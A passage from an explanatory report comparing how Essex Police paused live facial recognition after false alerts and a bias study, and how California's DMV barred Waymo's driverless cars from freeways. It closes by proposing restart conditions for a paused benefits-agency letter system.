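Both cases concern systems that the public had already encountered. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model, but this was a refusal to release rather than a pause.

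#### Live facial recognition in Essex

Essex Police uses cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alerts an officer when a match scores at least 55. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) records three false alerts in nine days.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 August 2025 | The software accepted a very small watchlist image that it should have rejected |
| 23 August 2025 | A match scored 55.19, just above the cut-off |
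| 26 August 2025 | A side-on image of a missing child produced a wrong match with a score of 75.46 |

Essex Police paused its live facial recognition deployments on 26 August. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* (2026) confirms that the force did so itself, before the data protection regulator audited it that November. The published accounts don't name the person who made the decision.

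The sources also disagree about what triggered the pause. Jennings says it followed the false alerts, whereas Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) says it followed a University of Cambridge study of bias. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) mentions both accuracy and bias. Perhaps the alerts started the pause and the study prolonged it, since Jennings also lists a pause among the responses to the study.

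National policy requires fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces, and the force had not breached that limit. Essex had recorded four false alerts in about 2.59 million faces, when the limit would have allowed nearly 2,600. Three false alerts in nine days could never have breached a limit that loose. A useful action limit would have been based on the system's normal performance, which until then was one false alert in about a year. The accounts give no preset limit for differences between groups.

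The Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past the cameras. The software correctly identified about ten more of every 100 Black participants than of every 100 white participants. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that four of the six people the software misidentified were Black, although only a quarter of the participants were. The researchers considered this unlikely to be due to chance alone. Essex Police nevertheless writes that neither of its two studies found disproportionate false identification. The second study, by the National Physical Laboratory, found no statistically significant bias at a cut-off of 55.

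Before resuming, the force raised the minimum image sizes, asked the supplier to reduce the bias, and consulted an ethics committee and the police's chief scientific adviser. It kept the cut-off at 55. The Laboratory had tested the software in May 2025, before the supplier changed it, and the force's account describes no independent test of the changed version. Jennings, who wrote the equality assessment, also authorises deployments.

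After a false alert in October 2024, the supplier had reconfigured the software to reject poor watchlist images, and the force expected this to prevent a repeat. The fix failed ten months later, when the software accepted an image that was even more obviously poor.

In its April 2026 procedure, Essex Police (2026) gives several people a role in stopping deployments. Operators must report concerns about the system's performance to the operation's commander, and a chief officer can veto a deployment before it starts.

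#### Waymo on freeways

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on 5 November. In another incident, a car tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets but kept operating on ordinary streets.

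The regulator therefore made the decision for California, and the company made it for everywhere else. The DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety", a judgement about danger that doesn't depend on a fixed number of incidents. Neither Sataua nor KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports a preset number that would have triggered the ban. The DMV had adopted rules in April that tightened its oversight and enforcement, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

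As in Essex, an earlier repair had not worked. Waymo had paused its freeway service after similar incidents in May, made corrections and gradually resumed the service from late July. The DMV said cars had kept entering construction zones despite those corrections.

The ban could also put passengers at greater risk if they switch to ordinary cars. Waymo says that over 270 million miles its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But those miles come from all types of road, and Waymo's software changed over that distance, as the researcher Bryan Reimer told Sataua. They are therefore weak evidence of how the cars behave around construction workers on a closed freeway. Because the fault arises in a particular place, pausing only the freeway service is a reasonable compromise.

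The restriction lasts until Waymo demonstrates effective correction. This condition establishes who must be convinced, but not what evidence would be enough. A measurable condition could require the cars to encounter 300 varied construction closures in supervised tests without entering any, which by the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1% per closure. A service that encounters thousands of closures would need a stricter test.

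### Restart conditions

The failed repairs in both cases are a reason to set restart conditions before the first pause. For the benefits agency, they could be:

1. Staff have found the cause and can reproduce the failure.
2. The repaired system meets the original acceptance criteria on new cases, and passes a separate test aimed at the failure.
3. Caseworkers have found and corrected the outputs affected since the fault began.
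4. Someone who did not make the repair has checked the evidence, and the director has signed the decision.
5. The system restarts on a small share of cases, with extra checks and a lower action limit for the first month.

Passing the original criteria is not enough to restart a paused system, because the system had passed them before it failed. If the letter system misread a new form, the agency might require 300 correct updates from that form, then restart with 500 updates in the first week and check them all.

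Restarting the system should be quicker after a false alarm. If caseworkers recheck the 17 suspected errors and find that ten were correct updates, the duty manager should be able to restart the system the same day and record why. Otherwise, every false alarm would lead to days of manual work, and managers would become reluctant to pause the system.

If nobody can find the cause of a fault, the agency should set a date by which the director must either approve a narrower use, with the fault recorded as a known risk, or retire the system, as Amsterdam did after its pilot.
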